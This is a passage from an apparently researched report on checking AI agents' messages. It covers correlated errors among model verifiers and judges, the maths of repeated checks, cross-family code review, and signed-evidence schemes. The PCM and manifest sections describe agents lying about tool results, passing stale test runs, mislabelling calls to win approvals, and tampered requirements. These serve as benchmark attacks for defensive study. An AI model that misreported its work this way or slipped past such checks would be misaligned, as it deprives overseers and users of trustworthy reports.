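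A good verifier can also make a weak sender nearly as useful as a stronger one. On 181 fairly easy maths problems, Gemma 2 9B was 10.3 points less accurate than Gemma 2 27B, but the gap fell to 2.5 points after GPT-4o filtered both models' answers.

### The price of a cheap verifier

Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026), in *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots*, examined the same problem in cascades, which try to save money by having a cheap model answer every query and a verifier decide which answers to pass to a more expensive model. The researchers used maths problems with known solutions, which they hid from the verifier, so they could count how many wrong answers it accepted.

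On school maths problems, GPT-4o-mini accepted 12% of the wrong answers from Qwen2.5 0.5B and 55% of those from Qwen2.5 14B. The three largest Qwen models, from 7 to 32 billion parameters, had similar rates. On harder problems answered by Qwen2.5 7B, GPT-4o-mini accepted 42% of the wrong answers, while GPT-4.1 and GPT-5-mini accepted between 5 and 9%.

Rajput and colleagues say a verifier might accept a wrong answer either because it shares the author model's failings or because it lacks the ability to find a subtle mistake. In their tests, the author was always a Qwen model and the verifier an OpenAI model, so they attribute the rise in accepted wrong answers with author size to a gap in ability. This suggests that a verifier from another company can still miss most of a capable sender's errors.

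That separation isn't complete. The researchers never tried a Qwen verifier, so they didn't measure how much a shared family would add. A larger Qwen model may also make mistakes more like GPT-4o-mini's, even though different companies trained the two. Each author model's errors came from whichever questions it got wrong, so the larger models' errors came from harder questions. Zhou and colleagues largely avoided this problem.

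Stronger verifiers caught nearly all the errors on the harder problems, but GPT-4.1 rejected 46% of answers when only 39% were wrong. Rajput and colleagues conclude that paying for a better verifier cancels the savings, which seems too strong given their own figures. Out of 100 answers, GPT-4.1 would reject about 37 of the 39 wrong ones and 9 of the 61 right ones. Even a perfect verifier would reject 39, so most of the expense comes from the cheap model's errors. About 96% of the answers GPT-4.1 accepted would be right.

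A cheap verifier can also underestimate the error rate of the answers it accepts. In one experiment, researchers repeatedly trained the cheap model on corrections to the answers that GPT-4o-mini had rejected. This made the cheap model worse, and the true error rate of the system's output ranged from 14 to 32%, while the rate estimated using GPT-4o-mini stayed near 3%. This was a single training run, but no verifier can count the errors it accepts. To measure its false-acceptance rate, a receiver needs a sample of messages with independently established answers.

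### When a weaker outsider beats a stronger relative

A checker's usefulness depends on how much more often it accepts a particular sender's right answers than that sender's wrong ones. Neither the checker's family nor its ability determines this alone. The table shows three invented checkers for a sender that is right 60% of the time.

| Checker | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Accepted answers that are right |
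|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger relative | 95% | 50% | 74% |
| Weaker outsider | 80% | 30% | 80% |
| Much weaker outsider | 60% | 45% | 67% |

The weaker model from another family does better than the model from the sender's family because it catches enough of the errors that the same-family model shares with the sender to make up for its lower ability. However, it rejects 12 right answers out of every 60, compared with 3 for the same-family model. The much weaker model from another family does worse than the same-family model because its independence doesn't make up for its lack of ability.

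In practice, weak models from other families have often been worse at checking answers than the model that wrote them. *When Does a Second Model Help?* tested GPT-5.4 and two Gemini 2.5 models as reviewers of the texts and code by Claude Opus 4.6 described earlier. Gemini 2.5 Flash, the cheapest of the three, scored lower than Claude did when Claude reviewed its work in the same session it wrote it. GPT-5.4 scored about the same as Claude reviewing in a fresh session.

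The other models were more useful as an addition to a Claude review. One fresh Claude review plus one review by another model found 56.7% of the inserted errors, compared with 42.7% for two fresh Claude reviews. But the mixed pair did not do significantly better than two GPT-5.4 reviews, so GPT-5.4's ability may explain the gain just as well as its independence does. Testing with inserted errors is another limitation. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) argues that a verifier can be excellent at finding such errors and still miss the author's own.

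On hard questions, a weak verifier may also reject a right answer because it differs from the verifier's own wrong one. In one group of hard problems, Zhou and colleagues found a mistake in the verifier's own solution in 39.1% of the cases where it rejected a right answer. The gap between a weak verifier (Qwen2.5 7B) and a strong one (GPT-4o) narrowed on very hard problems and when a strong model wrote the answers, but neither verifier helped much in those cases.

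Model family is also an unreliable guide to which models make different errors. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026), a Gemma model's errors were more like those of a 27B Qwen model than a different-sized Qwen model's were, contrary to the paper's prediction. The best of six arrangements combined 27B models that proposed verdicts with a 9B auditor. It shared the fewest errors with the 27B judge and improved on it by 10.0 points. An arrangement of only 9B models shared the most errors with the judge and improved on it by 3.0 points. Six arrangements are too few to establish a rule, but a receiver would do better to compare the errors two models actually make than to compare their developers.

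### Whether the strongest models still differ

Strong models may tend to make the same errors even when they come from different companies. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) tested models on RewardBench, a benchmark that requires choosing the better of two responses. The errors of frontier models from different companies had an average correlation of 0.42, close to the 0.40 among Gemini models. The correlation between a frontier model and a less accurate open model was only 0.07.

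A weak judge makes many errors on items that a strong judge finds easy, and these lower the correlation without helping the receiver, so the low figure alone is not a reason to prefer the weaker model from another family. A weak model is useful only if it catches the strong model's errors without rejecting too many right answers. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) also found correlated errors across vendors and across two kinds of judge, and passing cases from one judge to another brought only small gains.

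*Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) seems to point to the opposite conclusion. It tested Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 as judges of whether an agent's work met a list of requirements. Their errors overlapped by 16.1% on research tasks and 20.6% on coding tasks, which the paper calls surprisingly low.

The two results are less contradictory than they look. If two judges each err on 10% of items, independently of each other, both will be wrong on only about 5% of the items that at least one of them gets wrong. An overlap of 16 to 21% could therefore be well above chance. At the same error rates, a correlation of 0.42 would mean an overlap of about 31%.

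Differences in strictness can also reduce the overlap between models' errors. In the coding tasks, GPT-5.4 often treated optional conditions as requirements. A strict judge errs mostly by rejecting good work and a permissive one by accepting bad work, so their errors rarely coincide. For a receiver, the useful figure is how many of the wrong answers accepted by one model are rejected by the other.

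*LLMs as a Jury* (2026) provides more encouraging evidence for having models from other families check answers. A panel of Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking selected from answers written by Qwen3-235B. Its selections were more accurate than a single-model verifier's on all seven benchmarks, by 1.7 to 26.7 points. However, the panel and the single verifier differed in the number of judges, their ability and how they decided, as well as in model family. Testing an equally capable panel from Qwen's own family would show how much of the gain comes from using other families.

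### One company's model reviewing another's

Some coding products already use cross-family review. In April 2026, GitHub introduced Rubber Duck, an experimental review agent for its Copilot command-line tool, in which a GPT model reviews work done by a Claude model. In May, GitHub (2026) added Claude reviews of work by GPT models and upgraded the reviewer of Claude's work from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5. According to GitHub's *About the rubber duck agent*, the tool chooses a reviewer that contrasts with the model in use and skips the review if no suitable model is available.

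Copilot can request a review when it gets stuck, after drafting a plan, after making a complex change, or after writing tests but before running them. In one example, the reviewer flagged that a proposed scheduler would start and immediately exit without running any jobs. In another, it found three files that relied on stored data the new code had stopped writing.

GitHub tested the reviewer on SWE-Bench Pro, a set of difficult programming problems from real projects. Adding a GPT-5.4 reviewer to Claude Sonnet 4.6 closed 74.7% of the performance gap between Sonnet alone and the stronger Claude Opus 4.6. On problems that involved at least three files and would normally take 70 or more steps, the reviewer raised Sonnet's score by 3.8%.

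These results show that the reviewer helped, but not that it helped because it came from a different model family. GitHub reports no test with a Claude reviewer. The obvious comparison would be Opus 4.6 reviewing Sonnet's work, which would add a strong second model from the same family. Even a second copy of Sonnet might have helped. *VeriHarness* (2026) explains that a verifier running on the same model can benefit from a narrower task, from seeing several attempts side by side, and from looking up evidence for one disputed claim.

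Rubber Duck also leaves the final decision to the model whose work it reviews. Copilot reads the critique, reasons about it and shows the user what it changed. The critique is therefore another message that Copilot has to judge, and a wrong one could lead it to replace correct code.

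## Repeated checks that share the same errors

A receiver that doesn't trust a single check can run several and accept a message only if it passes them all, as DeepSeekMath-V2 did with its proofs. If each check accepts 30% of wrong claims and the checks err independently, two checks accept 9% of wrong claims and five accept 0.24%. But a payments agent that misreads a late-fee clause on the first check may well misread it on the next four. In *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses*, Han (2026) calculates how much such shared errors reduce the value of extra checks.

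### Why errors that pass once tend to pass again

Han gives each wrong claim its own probability α of passing a check. An obvious slip might have an α of 0.1 and a plausible misreading an α of 0.5. In this model, repeated checks of one claim are independent and share the same α, so the claim passes all k checks with probability αᵏ. Averaging αᵏ over all wrong claims gives the share that pass all k checks, written E[αᵏ].

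Let p₀ be the share of incoming claims that are right, and assume for now that every right claim passes. The reliability after k checks, meaning the share of accepted claims that are right, follows from the same calculation as for a single check:

r_k = p₀ / (p₀ + (1 − p₀) E[αᵏ])

If every wrong claim has the same α, errors disappear quickly as k grows. They disappear more slowly when α varies, because early checks remove the errors that are easy to catch and leave those more likely to pass. For example, if 50 of 100 wrong messages are slips with an α of 0.1 and the other 50 are misreadings with an α of 0.5, the average α is 0.3. About 5 slips and 25 misreadings pass the first check, so the second check accepts 43% of the wrong messages that reach it instead of 30%. After two checks, 13 errors remain, compared with 9 if every error had an α of 0.3. After five checks, 1.6 remain, nearly all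 of them misreadings, compared with 0.24.

### What five checks achieve

Han describes how much α varies by the correlation between two verdicts on the same wrong claim:

ρ = Var(α) / (ᾱ(1 − ᾱ))

Here ᾱ is the average of α. The correlation is 0 if every wrong claim has the same chance of passing, and 1 if each one either always passes or never does. In the example with slips and misreadings, it is 0.19.

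The paper's main example assumes that half of all claims are right and that ᾱ and ρ are both 0.3. The values of α follow a beta distribution, which can take many shapes between 0 and 1. The table compares this case with independent checks.

| Checks | Errors left out of 1,000, independent | Errors left out of 1,000, correlated | Reliability, independent | Reliability, correlated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
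| 1 | 300 | 300 | 76.9% | 76.9% |
| 2 | 90 | 153 | 91.7% | 86.7% |
| 3 | 27 | 95 | 97.4% | 91.3% |
| 5 | 2 | 49 | 99.8% | 95.3% |
| 10 | Fewer than 1 | 18 | 99.9994% | 98.2% |

The first check catches 70% of the errors, but the fifth catches only 26% of those that reach it. Someone who assumed the checks were independent would expect about 1 in 400 accepted claims to be wrong after five checks, but the true figure is about 1 in 21. The first row is the same whether or not the checks are independent, so testing a single check can't reveal the difference.

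### A ceiling on reliability

In this example every error has some chance of getting caught, so reliability keeps creeping towards 100%. A shared blind spot can remove that chance. If the checker always accepts 10% of wrong claims, E[αᵏ] can't fall below 0.1 however many checks it runs. When half of all claims are right, reliability can't exceed:

0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 90.9%

This limit holds even if the checker catches every other error on the first attempt. The checks can multiply the odds that a claim is right by at most ten. If 80% of claims are right at the start, the checks can raise that to at most 97.6%.

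The bookkeeping agent that copied 40 of its 100 wrong figures from a false document is a more severe case. Checks that rely on the same document accept all 40, so if half of all figures are right, at most 71% of the accepted figures can be right.

### When extra checks do harm

Real checkers also reject some right claims. Let β be a right claim's chance of passing a check, which can vary from claim to claim just as α does. The formula becomes:

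r_k = p₀E[βᵏ] / (p₀E[βᵏ] + (1 − p₀)E[αᵏ])

Han illustrates this with a checker that accepts right claims 67% of the time on average and wrong ones 30% of the time, as before. Half of the claims are again right.

| Checks | Right claims left out of 1,000 | Wrong claims left out of 1,000 | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 667 | 300 | 69.0% |
| 3 | 330 | 95 | 77.6% |
| 5 | 181 | 49 | 78.7% |
| 10 | 55 | 18 | 75.1% |
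| 20 | 10 | 6 | 62.3% |

Reliability peaks at five checks. The sixth check accepts 78% of the errors that passed the first five, compared with 76% of the right claims that did. Verifier gain, the improvement over the sender's own accuracy, falls from 29 points after five checks to 12 after twenty. The decline occurs because most of the claims that almost always pass in this example are errors. With independent checks that had the same average rates, reliability would have kept improving.

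A system that asks for a new answer after each rejection returns the answers that pass, and the formula gives the share of those that are right. If 10 right answers and 6 wrong ones pass, further attempts produce more of both in the same proportion. Han seems too optimistic in saying that false rejections only add time in such a system.

There is some evidence that real false rejections are unevenly distributed. *VerifierBench* (2026) tested programs that language models wrote to check agents' work. Between 88 and 96% of the false rejections came from programs that rejected everything on their task. In one batch, about a third of the 222 programs did this. Such a program would never accept a right answer, even if it were rerun. But it also rejects every wrong answer, so it doesn't match Han's example, where the checks remove right claims faster than the remaining wrong ones.

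### Estimating the correlation

A receiver can estimate ρ from a sample of errors that the sender made itself, not errors inserted for the test, with the right answers established independently. The receiver asks the checker for at least two verdicts on each error, at a temperature above 0 so that the verdicts can differ.

For example, a checker might judge 1,000 wrong claims twice each, accepting 153 both times, 294 once and 553 not at all. It accepted 600 of 2,000 times, so ᾱ is 0.3. Independent verdicts would have accepted only 90 claims twice. The estimate is:

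ρ = (0.153 − 0.3²) / (0.3 × 0.7) = 0.3

Two verdicts per claim aren't enough to predict reliability after five checks, though. Consider a checker that always accepts 11.4% of wrong claims and accepts each of the others with a probability of 21%. It also has an ᾱ of 0.3 and a ρ of 0.3, so this test can't distinguish it from the checker in the table of correlated checks. But its reliability after five checks is 89.7%, compared with 95.3% for the one in the table, and can never exceed 89.8%. A receiver that plans to run five checks should therefore collect five verdicts on each labelled error and measure the share of errors that pass all five. This share is a direct estimate of E[α⁵] and requires no assumption about how α varies.

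Estimating the ceiling takes much more data. An error that passes each check 97% of the time will pass five in a row 86% of the time, so five verdicts barely distinguish it from an error that always passes. It will pass 50 in a row only 22% of the time. In Han's simulations, the two kinds of error looked nearly the same with five verdicts and clearly different with 50.

Han tested the method only on simulated data, with 4,000 claims per experiment. When the true correlation was 0.30, two verdicts per claim gave an estimate of 0.274, and three or more gave almost exact estimates. A model fitted to eight verdicts per claim predicted 95.4% reliability after five checks, and the true value was 95.3%. These tests show that the estimates work when the model's assumptions hold, but not that real checkers meet those assumptions or that their correlation is near 0.3.

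The model also treats the checks as interchangeable, which suits repeated calls to one AI model better than calls to a mix of them. With two different checkers, the ceiling depends on how many errors both always accept. Suppose half of all claims are right and each checker always accepts 10% of the sender's errors. If these are the same errors, the ceiling stays at 90.9%. If only a fifth of them are the same, 2% of errors always get past both checkers and the ceiling rises to 98.0%. Han therefore recommends changing the model family, the type of input or the source of evidence instead of adding more checks.

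### How often models choose the same wrong answer

The benefit of changing models depends on how often different models make the same errors. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured this in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, using answers from two public leaderboards. One had 71 models and 14,042 four-option questions, and the other had 349 models and 12,032 questions, most with ten options.

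When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on the four-option questions and 42% on the others. Models that picked wrong options at random would have matched 33% and 13% of the time. Accurate models matched more often than weak ones, even when they came from different companies. After adjustment for accuracy, coming from the same company raised the match rate by only about 2 percentage points on the first leaderboard and 7 on the second, where the adjustment also covered features such as size and architecture. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them.

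Some of this agreement comes from the questions. People who write multiple-choice questions try to make the wrong options tempting, so two models can choose the same one even if they have little else in common. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) adjusted for this by estimating how strongly each question's wrong answers attracted other models. The study tested 38 models, including GPT-5.6, on ten benchmarks. On its scale, 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is the maximum possible.

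They also looked for a way to predict which models would share errors. They collected the models' responses to 100 open-ended prompts and measured how much better two models' texts compressed together than separately, adjusting for the characters each text contained. Pairs with the most similar texts averaged 0.167 on the agreement scale, and the least similar pairs averaged 0.086. A receiver could use text similarity to shortlist checkers without labelled answers, but the relationship was weak, and even the least similar pairs agreed on errors more than chance would predict.

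Kim and colleagues also used some models as judges that marked an answer right whenever it matched their own. A receiver that re-derives a claim and compares the results does much the same. The judges overestimated the accuracy of weaker models because they accepted wrong answers that matched their own. They underestimated stronger models because they rejected right answers to questions that they had got wrong themselves.

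### Judges favour models that resemble them

Models that are often right will often agree, even if they have nothing else in common. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, therefore used a measure of similarity that subtracts this expected agreement:

Similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Suppose two models are each right on 80% of questions with four options. If their answers were unrelated, both would be right 64% of the time and would choose the same wrong option 1.3% of the time, so they would be expected to agree on 65.3% of questions. If they actually agree on 79%, their similarity is 0.39. The full measure also accounts for the models' confidence by using the probabilities they assign to each option.

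Goel and colleagues applied this similarity measure to 130 models on two sets of difficult questions. They compared each model with others of roughly equal accuracy from different developers and found that similarity rose with accuracy. Harder questions produced only slightly more similarity, so difficulty doesn't seem to explain the trend. If the trend continues, a receiver that upgrades to a more capable checker may get a somewhat less independent one.

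Nine models then judged answers from 39 models to 8,707 questions, this time without answer options. The judges had to say whether each answer was correct without seeing a reference answer. All nine accepted more answers from models similar to themselves. After adjusting for the accuracy of the model being judged, the correlation between similarity and acceptance ranged from 0.35 to 0.65.

In one case, Qwen2.5 72B, acting as judge, accepted 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5 7B and 67% of those from Llama 3.1 70B. On the multiple-choice versions of the questions, however, the smaller Qwen model had answered only 41% correctly and the Llama model 51%. If their accuracy was the same without options, the judge must have accepted at least 51% of the smaller Qwen model's wrong answers and at least 33% of the Llama model's. These figures are rough because models usually find questions harder without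 options. The study also can't show that similarity caused the leniency, because the researchers couldn't make a model less similar without also changing its ability.

### Nine judges worth two votes

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how much independent evidence a panel of nine AI judges provides. The judges came from seven model families and included GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the main test, they classified 1,000 pairs of sentences by whether one followed from the other, contradicted it or did neither. Kohli took the majority view of 100 human annotators as the right answer.

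The calculation uses a formula from survey statistics for the number of independent votes that would carry as much information as k correlated ones:

Effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

Here φ is the average correlation between two judges' errors, which was 0.391. The nine judges were worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18 independent votes. Adding more judges of this kind could never make the panel worth more than 1 / 0.391, or about 2.6 votes.

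The panel's majority vote was right on 72.0% of the pairs, while the best single judge scored 71.8%. All nine judges agreed on 319 pairs and were wrong on 9.1% of those. Independent judges with the same accuracy would have been wrong on about 0.02%. (That the unanimous verdicts were right 90.9% of the time, the same figure as the ceiling in Han's example, is a coincidence.)

Human annotators often disagreed about these sentences, so some of the errors may be defensible readings. But even on the 179 pairs where at least 80% of annotators agreed, the panel was worth only 2.67 votes. Changing the prompt's wording or the temperature made almost no difference, and asking the judges to reason step by step reduced the panel's worth to 1.94 votes.

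Two other papers applied the same formula to different panels.

| Panel | Judges | Average error correlation | Effective votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli, sentence pairs | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| Kohli, choosing the better of two responses | 9 | 0.44 | 2.0 |
| *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, open models | 10 | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| *SynthAVE*, labels for online shopping | 21 | 0.36 | 2.6 |

The panel with the most effective votes in *Agreement Overstates Evidence* isn't necessarily the most accurate, because weak judges' errors also lower the correlation between judges.

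The papers differ on how much model family matters. In *SynthAVE* (2026), the average correlation between judges was 0.53 within families and 0.34 across them. Some of its 21 judges were the same model with a different prompt, and changing the prompt added little compared with changing the family. In Kohli's panel, the averages were closer, at about 0.44 within families and 0.39 across them, and the most similar pair, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro (0.60), came from different families. Adding a second family therefore tends to help, but every panel still had far fewer effective votes than judges.

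Kohli's 0.391 describes how often two judges err on the same items, whether by wrongly accepting or wrongly rejecting them. It can't replace the 0.3 in Han's example, a correlation that describes only whether a wrong claim that passes once will pass again.

### When every model fails at once

An average over pairs also can't show how often all the checks fail together. Three checkers might each accept 50 of 100 wrong claims, with any two accepting 25 in common. In one case, all three accept the same 25 claims, and each accepts another 25 that the other two reject. In another, each pair accepts a different 25 that the third checker rejects, so no wrong claim passes all three. The correlation between any two checkers is zero in both cases, but requiring all three to accept lets through 25% of the wrong claims in the first case and none in the second.

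Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, found that models fail together more often than their pairwise correlations suggest. All 67 models tested, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, were wrong on the same 5.2% of 330 maths problems without answer options. A standard statistical model based on the pairwise correlations predicted about 2.3%. The 5.2% is only 17 problems, with a 95% interval of 3.0 to 8.1%. Some of the 17 may have faulty reference answers, which would make every model look wrong.

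A system that picks one of the 67 models' answers can't be right on more than 94.8% of these problems, because all the models are wrong on the other 5.2%. Their wrong answers may differ, though, so the share of problems on which all 67 make the same error may be lower than 5.2%. A receiver that compares the answers would notice such differences, and it can also accept none of the answers.

### How 60% and 9.6% can both be true

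These results seem to conflict with Tan and colleagues' finding that Llama 3.1 70B shared only 9.6% of Qwen2.5-14B's self-consistent errors, but the studies counted different things and divided by different totals.

| Source | What counts as overlap | Out of | Answer format | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | Two models choose the same wrong option | Questions both got wrong | Four options | 60% |
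| Kim and colleagues | Two models choose the same wrong option | Questions both got wrong | Mostly ten options | 42% |
| Kim and colleagues | Two models choose the same wrong option | Questions at least one got wrong | Both sets | About 24% |
| Tan and colleagues | Both models give the same wrong answer in every sample | One model's self-consistent errors | Free text | 9.6% |
| Chen | All 67 models are wrong | All questions | Free-form maths | 5.2% |

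The 24% is a regression estimate for two models of average accuracy from different companies. It comes from the same answers as the 60% and the 42%, so only the denominator has changed. Tieman and Markou also count questions that at least one model got wrong. Their four example pairs on GPQA Diamond ranged from 2% to 47%, so an average can be a poor guide to a particular pair.

An invented example shows how much these measures can differ. The sender and the checker each get 70 questions wrong. Both are wrong on 40 questions, so at least one is wrong on 100. On 24 of the 40, they give the same wrong answer.

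- Out of the questions both got wrong, the overlap is 24 in 40, or 60%.
- Out of the questions at least one got wrong, it is 24 in 100, or 24%.
- Out of the sender's errors, it is 24 in 70, or 34%.
- If the checker repeats the shared answer in every sample on only 7 of the 24 questions, the overlap by that stricter standard is 7 in 70, or 10%.

The 34% figure is the false-acceptance rate for a receiver that accepts a message when the checker's answer matches it. The 60% figure is too high because it excludes the sender's errors on questions the checker got right. The 10% figure is too low because it excludes shared errors that the checker doesn't repeat every time.

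Tan and colleagues also used free-text answers, which leave more room for two models to be wrong in different ways. If two models both get a yes/no question wrong, they must give the same answer, so the overlap by Kim and colleagues' main measure would be 100%.

However, removing the options doesn't reduce every kind of overlap. When Chen asked the GPQA Diamond questions without options, there were 12.7% that no model answered correctly, and this share was lower with options. With four options, at least one model in a large group is likely to pick the right one, even by guessing.

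The type of error matters too. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions. Forecasters can miss in the same direction because of an event nobody could have foreseen, so part of this correlation may not come from shared faults in the models. Unforeseeable events can't explain the errors that checkers share when they read a contract.

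### Measuring the overlap for one sender

A receiver needs to know how many of a particular sender's wrong claims, as a share of the total, pass all of the receiver's planned checks. None of the published figures gives that share, but the receiver can measure it by running the full set of checks on labelled errors from that sender. This works for repeated calls to one model and for a mix of models, and it doesn't depend on pairwise correlations or the shape of a distribution.

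It does require a lot of errors. If none of 100 labelled errors passes all the checks, the true share that passes could still be as high as about 3% (at 95% confidence). If half of all claims are right, a 3% share would mean 97% reliability. Supporting the 99.8% expected from independent checks would take more than 1,200 errors, with none passing. An accurate sender may take a long time to make that many, and its errors may change whenever its developer updates the model.

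## Messages that carry outside evidence

Every check so far relies on a model's judgment of whether a claim looks right, so none of them can confirm that a reported event, such as the client's phone approval, happened. Confirming it requires a record from a person or system, other than the sender, that observed the event. Ghosh designed Proof-Carrying Messages (PCM) to attach such records to the claims they support.

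### A refund request with records attached

In the paper's main example, agent A asks agent B to refund $120 on order 81. A claims that Alice approved refunds of up to $200 on the order, that the refund tests passed, and that A fetched the order from a particular web server. Normally B would have no evidence for these claims beyond A's message.

PCM places a service called the signer between A and its tools. The signer keeps a log that A can't write to and holds keys that A can't read. The process has four steps:

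1. **Log the call.** A submits each tool call to the signer, which allows it, refuses it or asks a person, and logs the decision.
2. **Run it.** For calls that matter, a separate program called the executor runs the tool and reports the result to the signer. If A runs the tool itself, the signer logs the result as A's own report.
3. **Send the message.** A writes the message and attaches the log records that support each claim. The signer then signs everything, but only under A's own identity.
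4. **Check it.** B checks the signature and the records using the signer's public key, without contacting A or the signer.

B also has to know that a record comes from the log. The signer computes a short fingerprint of each record, called a hash, and combines the hashes in pairs until only one is left, which it signs. This structure is called a Merkle tree. A attaches the hashes that B needs to recompute the final one from the record, about 20 for a log of a million records. If A changes even one character of the record, the result won't match the signed hash.

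Each claim then gets one of three results. It is proven if a record that didn't come from A confirms it. It is unproven if A attached no evidence or only its own report. It fails if the records fail verification or don't show what A claims. B rejects the whole message if any claim fails, and treats an unproven claim as A's word.

Alice's approval also produces a grant, which authorises A to request, within one hour, a refund of up to $200 on order 81. Some grants allow an agent to delegate its authority to another agent, but each delegation can only narrow the terms. A $200 limit could become $150 but not $250. B checks every delegation back to the person who gave the original approval. In Ghosh's demonstration, B accepts the $120 request but rejects one for $500, even though Alice's approval is genuine.

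### Matching the record to the claim

Signed logs are old technology, and most of the difficulty is in deciding whether a record supports a claim. For example, agents name their own tool calls, so an agent could give the name "refund-81-approved" to a call that only reads a file, get Alice to approve it, and cite her approval as permission for the refund. An early draft of PCM would have accepted this. The current version requires three linked records: the call that A proposed, the question the signer asked Alice, and her answer.

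Even a genuine approval may be for a different request. In an early test, a receiver that relied on PCM's verdict accepted Alice's approval of a $5 refund as support for a $50 one. Ghosh then added a check that the approval covers the current request. The check passes if the approved action and its details match the request exactly, or if the approval created the grant attached to the message.

Test results raise a similar problem, because a command can run tests and then report success even if they fail. PCM therefore accepts only plain commands that begin with one of 42 listed ways to run tests.

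### How many lies passed

Ghosh tested PCM on 926 messages built from real test runs, web requests, file changes and approvals. Of these, 712 were lies, including invented events, failed tests reported as passed, records copied from other runs, and grants with widened terms. The table compares PCM with other checks. AP2 is a protocol for signed payment authorisations, and the combination adds receipts from a public log and signed web requests.

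| What the receiver checks | Lies accepted, out of 712 |
|---|---|
| Nothing (plain A2A) | 712 |
| Only the signer's signature on the message | 643 |
| AP2 authorisations | 504 |
| AP2, log receipts and signed web requests combined | 365 |
| PCM | 10 |

PCM rejected 626 of the lies and marked 76 as resting on the sender's word. The agent's own report was the only support for 72 claims, and PCM treated none of them as proven.

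All ten lies that PCM accepted used stale evidence. In five, the sender cited a passing test run, although the code had since changed and the same tests had then failed. In the other five, the sender cited the first version of a file that had since changed. These ten were the only lies of this kind in the benchmark. The false-acceptance rate of 1.4% therefore mainly reflects how few stale records Ghosh included, and a sender that always cited stale records could get every lie accepted.

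Of 83 honest messages, B accepted 69 outright and 12 with a warning that the sender hadn't asked for a check on whether an approval covers the request. It wrongly rejected the other two. In both, an agent had reached a web server that replied "not found", which proves the contact, but PCM had logged the call as a failure. Ghosh had set four targets in advance and missed two of them. The missed targets were that no lies would pass and that at least 99% of properly supported honest claims would count as proven (97.4% did).

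The results may somewhat overstate how well PCM works. Its first version accepted 23 of 687 lies, and Ghosh fixed the causes of the 13 errors that didn't involve stale evidence before running the final test on much the same messages. Ghosh also chose the types of lie and built the models of the competing protocols from their specifications. An independent set of lies would be a better test. PCM is fast, though, checking a message in about a millisecond with no model calls.

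### What a valid record leaves unproved

A valid record shows that something happened, but not that the result still holds. A receiver can refuse records older than a few minutes, or older than the last change to the code or file in question. For now the sender chooses which records to attach, so PCM can't prove that something didn't happen. Ghosh proposes that future messages include every record since the claimed event, so that a sender couldn't leave out a later failure.

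A record of a passed test also reveals little about the test's quality. Some test programs report success even when their settings select no tests to run, so B must know which set of tests it will accept. B also has to trust the signer, and anyone who obtained the signer's key could forge approvals, messages and log records.

PCM wouldn't have recorded the client's phone approval, because the call didn't pass through the signer or anything that reports to it. For PCM to record it, the client would have had to approve the payment in a system connected to the signer. This kind of outside evidence therefore has to be set up before the event, and a receiver that becomes suspicious afterwards can't create it.

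### Authentic messages that leave something out

An agent can also send accurate records but omit part of what the user asked for. Suppose a customer wants a refund paid to the original card, and the agent that writes the request leaves out the card. Alice's approval and the test results would still pass PCM's checks. *Signed but Not Safe*, by Chen and colleagues, tests a way to protect the user's requirements.

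The orchestrator, which reads the user's request, writes a list called a manifest. Each item contains an exact quotation from the request and a condition that a program can test. For instance, "the two payments must not exceed $6,000 in total" becomes "payment 1 + payment 2 ≤ 6,000". Ordinary code does the rest:

1. **Filter.** It discards any item whose quotation doesn't appear in the request or whose condition isn't valid.
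2. **Sign.** It signs the list with a key that no model can see.
3. **Check on receipt.** It checks the signature, that the list belongs to the current task, and that every condition is well formed. If the signature is wrong, the system stops before any subagent starts work.
4. **Check the decision.** It tests the final decision against every condition. If the decision breaks one, the agent that made it gets one chance to correct it, after which the system declines to act.

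The researchers tested this on invented tasks about IT access, finance approvals and vendor setup. Each task had three settings to choose and two mandatory requirements, mixed with preferences and irrelevant text. The table shows the percentage of runs whose final decision broke a requirement. The number before each arrow is for runs where the orchestrator sent an ordinary structured list with no checks, and the number after it is for runs with a signed manifest.

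| What went wrong | Qwen3-8B | gpt-oss-20b | gemma-4-12b |
|---|---|---|---|
| No interference | 56.2 → 14.6 | 2.8 → 11.1 | 8.3 → 16.7 |
| Requirement changed in transit | 91.7 → 0 | 83.3 → 0 | 100 → 0 |
| Subagent received a false tool result | 64.6 → 14.6 | 0 → 11.1 | 2.8 → 16.7 |
| Orchestrator read a false line before signing | 79.2 → 37.5 | 72.2 → 63.9 | 97.2 → 97.2 |

Signing the manifest prevented all violations when someone changed a requirement in transit. With unsigned manifests, 50.0 to 91.7% of these runs still had violations, because the code checked the decision against the forged condition. The zero rate with signed manifests follows directly from the design, since the system refused the altered manifest and stopped. To complete the task, a working system would also need to fetch the original again.

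Without interference, the manifest reduced violations only for Qwen3-8B, and only because the model declined to act. Qwen3-8B decided correctly in 43.8% of runs with either method. For gpt-oss-20b, correct decisions fell from 97.2% to 63.9% with the manifest, mainly because the model produced no usable manifest on 8 of the 36 tasks. A receiver running a reliable model should therefore weigh the protection against tampering against the tasks it would lose.

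### Code compared with a language-model checker

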